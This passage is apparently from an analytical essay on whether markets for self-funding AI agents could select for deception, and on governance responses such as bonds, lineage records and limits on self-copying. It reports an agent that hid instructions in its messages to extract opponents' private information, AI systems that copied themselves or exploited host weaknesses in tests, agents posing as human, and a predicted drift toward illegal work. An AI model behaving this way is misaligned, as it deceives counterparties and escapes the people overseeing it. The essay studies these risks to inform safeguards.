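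The accounts of Spore.fun and Automaton do not establish that lying has ever earned an agent money and then been passed on to its offspring. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* includes a three-generation family tree, which shows that agents reproduced but not that any trait changed. At the rate in the earlier example of a correlated trait, two rounds of reproduction would raise false claims by only 0.4 standard deviations, which luck could easily hide in a small and volatile market. To detect such a change, researchers would have to count false claims by the founders and their descendants, and compare parents with agents that never reproduced.

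### Whether agents can cover their costs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how close AI systems are to sustaining themselves without people, and describes four levels. At the first, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by withdrawing access. At the second, the agent covers its own costs, but whoever runs its computer can still shut it down. At the third, it can set up copies elsewhere, so losing one does not end the lineage. At the fourth, it also revises its methods when markets or rules change.

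Qu and colleagues argue that the components for all four levels already exist and that such agents are possible in the near term. They are less impressed by existing examples, because most agents like those of Spore.fun depend on one source of income, usually a meme coin, and a change in one platform's policy could end that income.

An agent reaches the second level only if its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running its model, tools and computers, plus transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts. In another, the developer of a different model says it costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that revenue and that operating cost would have about $32 left for the week before any other expenses.

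Removing bankrupt agents favours deception most strongly where an agent's honest income is close to its running costs. Suppose an agent costs $168 a week to run and earns $160 honestly. It will eventually stop, but if misleading customers brings in another $12 a week, it survives. An agent that earns $300 honestly survives either way. If agents can use their surplus to pay for copies of themselves, deception also gives richer agents an advantage. The same $12 would raise the second agent's weekly surplus from $132 to $144, enough to pay for copies about 9 per cent faster.

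Qu and colleagues name four barriers. Benchmarks mostly test agents on isolated tasks, so there is little evidence that agents can earn a steady income in open markets. Platforms detect and ban automated accounts. Other parties can trick agents into handing over money or private information. Prices and rules also change, and agents that revise their own strategies may overreact to short-term results or break what used to work. Agents have become more capable since the paper came out in March 2026, but that probably helps more with reliability and adaptation than with platform bans.

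Some of these barriers would also affect honesty. For example, a platform that bans every AI agent it recognises gives an advantage to agents that pass as human. Conversely, swindles lower r by bankrupting gullible agents.

Qu and colleagues expect that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that illegal or borderline work pays better and drift towards it, even if its developer meant no harm. They point out that people already use language models for spam and phishing. Those cases show that such work can be profitable, but the drift is a prediction. They think training a model to respect legal and ethical limits should reduce the risk but not remove it.

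They also doubt that developers will give up control entirely at first. A developer who shares a wallet with the agent, or takes a cut of its surplus, profits from its work, and a shared wallet also lets the developer cut off the agent's funds. Early self-funding agents would then have an owner who can correct them but loses money by doing so.

### Copies that people make

A successful design can spread even if no agent copies itself, because people can copy it. Anyone may copy and alter Automaton's code, and Spore.fun's agents run on Eliza, another open framework. People also download, retrain and share models with public weights, and the original developer can't recall these copies. This copying and alteration provides inheritance and variation on a large scale.

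Income has less influence here because people may choose a template that is easy to install or that they have heard of. But if they look for templates that made money for others, their choices select for income, as in Willis and colleagues' simulation of users who copied higher earners. A prompt that misleads customers could then spread among owners who never read it closely.

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, by contrast, act for particular users, and the companies cover the running costs, partly from subscriptions. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes personal agents in the United States that negotiate their users' bills with customer service departments. An agent that gets a poor discount does not go bankrupt, and its company can retrain or withdraw the underlying model.

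The agents also seem to make rather similar choices. *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, a study by the investment firm a16z, tested Dots, Muse and two competitors in 11,307 runs. A product that one agent picked had a 73 per cent chance of being picked by at least one other, and in nearly a quarter of cases all four had the same favourite. This is evidence of limited variation in shopping, but it provides little evidence of how much the agents differ in honesty.

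Selection could still act on whole products. If users move to whichever agent saves them the most money, and bluffing saves money, developers have a reason to train agents that bluff. Sellers also face pressure to deceive. According to a16z, the agents choose largely by price and reviews, and Muse looks at only three product pages on average when it browses the web. A seller with false reviews has a good chance of deceiving such an agent.

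### Agents that traded for colleagues

Anthropic has run two experiments in which agents traded real goods but did not depend on the results to keep running. In one, *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of its San Francisco employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and how, and Anthropic gave each agent $100 to spend. Nobody intervened once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

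Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. When Opus sold an item in one of these mixed markets and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more for it on average. The average price of all items was about $20.

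People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Opus got better deals through bargaining skill, without needing to lie. But people who can't tell that they got a worse deal will also have trouble telling that someone misled them, which keeps p low.

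Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to whether it sold an item, or to the price it got once Anthropic controlled for the seller's original asking price. If Anthropic had copied agents each round in proportion to what they charged for the same item, Opus, with an advantage of about 18 per cent, would have gone from half of the sellers to nine-tenths in about 13 rounds. Aggressive instructions would have spread little or not at all, because copying agents by income can favour only traits that raise income.

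*Project Deal* produced false statements, though it did not measure deception. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agent gained nothing obvious from the story, so it looks more like an error than functional deception.

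The setting discouraged lying. Buyers and sellers worked for the same company and met to hand over the goods, so a buyer would see at once if a bicycle was not as described and would know who to blame. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive, and that agents working for companies may face very different incentives.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices exchanged books. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent ranked ten books, and its ranking agreed with the user's on 61 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent expected from guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly.

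According to Clubic, the 201 participants' agents were told either to be ruthless or to make sure that everyone else left with a book too. The considerate agents accepted lower-ranked books twice as often as the ruthless ones. Ruthlessness improved an agent's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while running on Opus instead of Haiku improved it by 0.12. If scores had decided which agents to copy, Opus would at first have spread about six times as fast as the ruthless instruction.

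Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a larger contest at MIT. The agents bargained over matters such as job contracts and leases. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents tricked its opponents into revealing private information by hiding instructions in its messages. Yet warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Copying the contest's winners might therefore have spread both friendliness and hidden instructions.

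The table compares these arrangements. The entries for Automaton follow its design, since there are no figures on how it works in practice.

| Feature | Automaton | Spore.fun | Open models and templates | Dots and Muse | *Project Deal* and *Project Swap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents differ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| Successful agents are copied | Yes, by the agents | Yes, with a vote on traits | Yes, by people | Only by the developer | No |
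| Income decides what runs | Yes | Token price does | Sometimes | Only for the whole product | No |
| Rivalrous resource | Customers' money | Buyers' money and attention | Depends on use | Yes, when bargaining | Goods and money |
| Claims hard to check | Depends on the work | Yes | Depends on use | Often | Less so, goods change hands in person |
| Cheap new identities | Probably, through children | Probably, through new tokens | Yes | No, tied to a user | No |
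| No owner corrects conduct | Creator may audit | Largely | Depends on the user | No, the company can | No, Anthropic ran the market |

Spore.fun comes closest to having all seven, and Automaton would follow if its agents earned enough to reproduce and their creators stopped watching. Both are marginal projects. Ordinary commercial agents mostly lack the link between an individual agent's income and its survival, but they operate where much more money is at stake. If they become deceptive, it will more likely be because a developer trained them on commercial results or an owner kept the prompt that sold best.

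### Changing the rules of the market

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people design agent markets instead of letting them grow unplanned. Its main concept is permeability, or how freely an agent economy exchanges value with the human one. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to a vast and highly permeable agent economy.

A closed market would break the link between income and survival. Agents would earn credits that they couldn't spend outside the market, so they couldn't use them to buy computing power, and the operator would decide which agents keep running. Fraud would also do less harm to outsiders. But an agent confined to such a market can't book a real flight or sell a real bicycle, so closing the market removes much of the reason for having agents trade.

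Tomašev and colleagues also consider auctions as a fair way to allocate resources. Their effect on honesty depends on the pricing rule. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can't lower its price by pretending to value the item less, and it risks losing an item it would have been glad to buy. Bidders can still collude, however.

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) demonstrates a marketplace in which ordinary program code sets the price. The buyer gives the code a private maximum and the seller gives it a private minimum. If a deal is possible, the code chooses the midpoint between the seller's minimum and either the buyer's maximum or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If the catalogue price is at least $1,000, a buyer willing to pay up to $1,000 and a seller willing to accept $910 would trade at $955.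 The agents can still talk, but a bluff like that of Liu and colleagues' trained buyer would not affect the price, so the bluff's r is zero.

A seller still has a reason to overstate its minimum price. If it enters $970 instead of $910, it receives $985, which is $30 more, and it loses the sale only if the buyer's limit is below $970. In Cognizant's demonstration, the language model can't choose the seller's bid, but the company that programs the bidding can. The arbiter also rules out flexible bargains, such as a lower price in return for a later check-in, unless someone has programmed them in advance.

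Tomašev and colleagues also propose mission economies, which would organise agents around a collective goal. Like the robots' shared colony score, this raises w but measures each agent's contribution poorly, and it also requires someone to choose the goal.

### Checks and lasting identities

Verification raises p and, where the check comes before the sale, lowers r. If an inspection always exposes a lie, inspecting just over a third of deals at random is enough to raise p from 10 per cent to above the 40 per cent that deters an indifferent sender in the earlier example. These inspections may cost little for a bicycle but a lot for legal advice.

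A penalty deters lying only if the agent can't escape it. Automaton registers each agent on a public blockchain so that others can recognise it, but an agent can still abandon a name with a bad reputation. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could require self-funding agents to carry insurance or post a bond, and allow authorities to freeze their funds. If a lie gains an agent 2 and victims detect one lie in ten, the bond has to exceed 20, twice the value of the resource in the example. Bonds that large would keep out honest newcomers with little money, and tying agents' identities to real people reduces privacy. Qu and colleagues also warn against giving agents full legal personality, because people could use an agent to avoid liability for harm they had planned.

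Realtid reports a suggestion from the research on *Project Swap* that agents may need certification, similar to the licensing exams for human brokers, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Testing agents for false statements would raise p before they entered the market, but testing how well they understand and serve their clients would not, because an agent can be entirely loyal to its client while misleading everyone else.

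### Control over copying and inheritance

Müller and colleagues, like Boudry, support restrictions on self-copying. These restrictions affect selection but not what an agent gains by lying. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues point to tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They compare the situation to the time before the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists already knew how such a virus could reach humans and stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

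*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that AI agents doing AI research work in closed environments, with no web access and no ability to obtain computing resources on their own. This would prevent an agent from using its income to run more copies of itself. It would also cause delays, because a person would have to approve every expansion, including harmless ones.

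Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect to stop a lineage from growing. If a self-copying population adds 10 per cent a week and people shut down 8 per cent, it doubles in about 35 weeks. If they shut down 12 per cent, it halves in about the same time. Qu and colleagues argue that central control will make self-sustaining agents rarer without eliminating them, and that even a few could do disproportionate harm. Bans also don't cover the most common route, in which a person sees that a deceptive agent makes money and copies it by hand.

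Rana and Singh's proposal covers human copying as well. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions;
- something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training;
- rewards, engagement, market performance or the need to survive or evade control exert selection pressure;
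- the system can reach the outside world, for instance through a browser, cloud services or a robot.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) came from. Releases would have to meet fixed conditions: agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that its developer can revoke, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance.

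Lineage records could make detection far more effective. Suppose a deceptive prompt has 50 copies, and investigators have a 2 per cent chance of catching each one in a given month. Without records, they remove one copy a month on average and leave the other 49 in use. With records, they can identify all 50 after finding one, and the chance of finding at least one in a month is about 64 per cent. Keeping these records requires a large archive that may hold users' private information, and anonymous developers are the least likely to keep one.

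*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds a way to use such records. Evaluators would measure the same risk under the same conditions in every version, and track the rate of harm separately from the total. If a lineage's lies fall from two to one per thousand deals while its business grows from 1,000 to 10,000 deals, its agents lie less often, but the total number of lies rises from two to ten.

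Rana and Singh's five properties show whether a system can evolve, but not in which direction. Two markets could score the same even if customers in one inspect what they buy and customers in the other never learn whether the seller told the truth. To assess the risk of deception, evaluators would also need to estimate s, r, p and c and identify who keeps the money when a lie succeeds.
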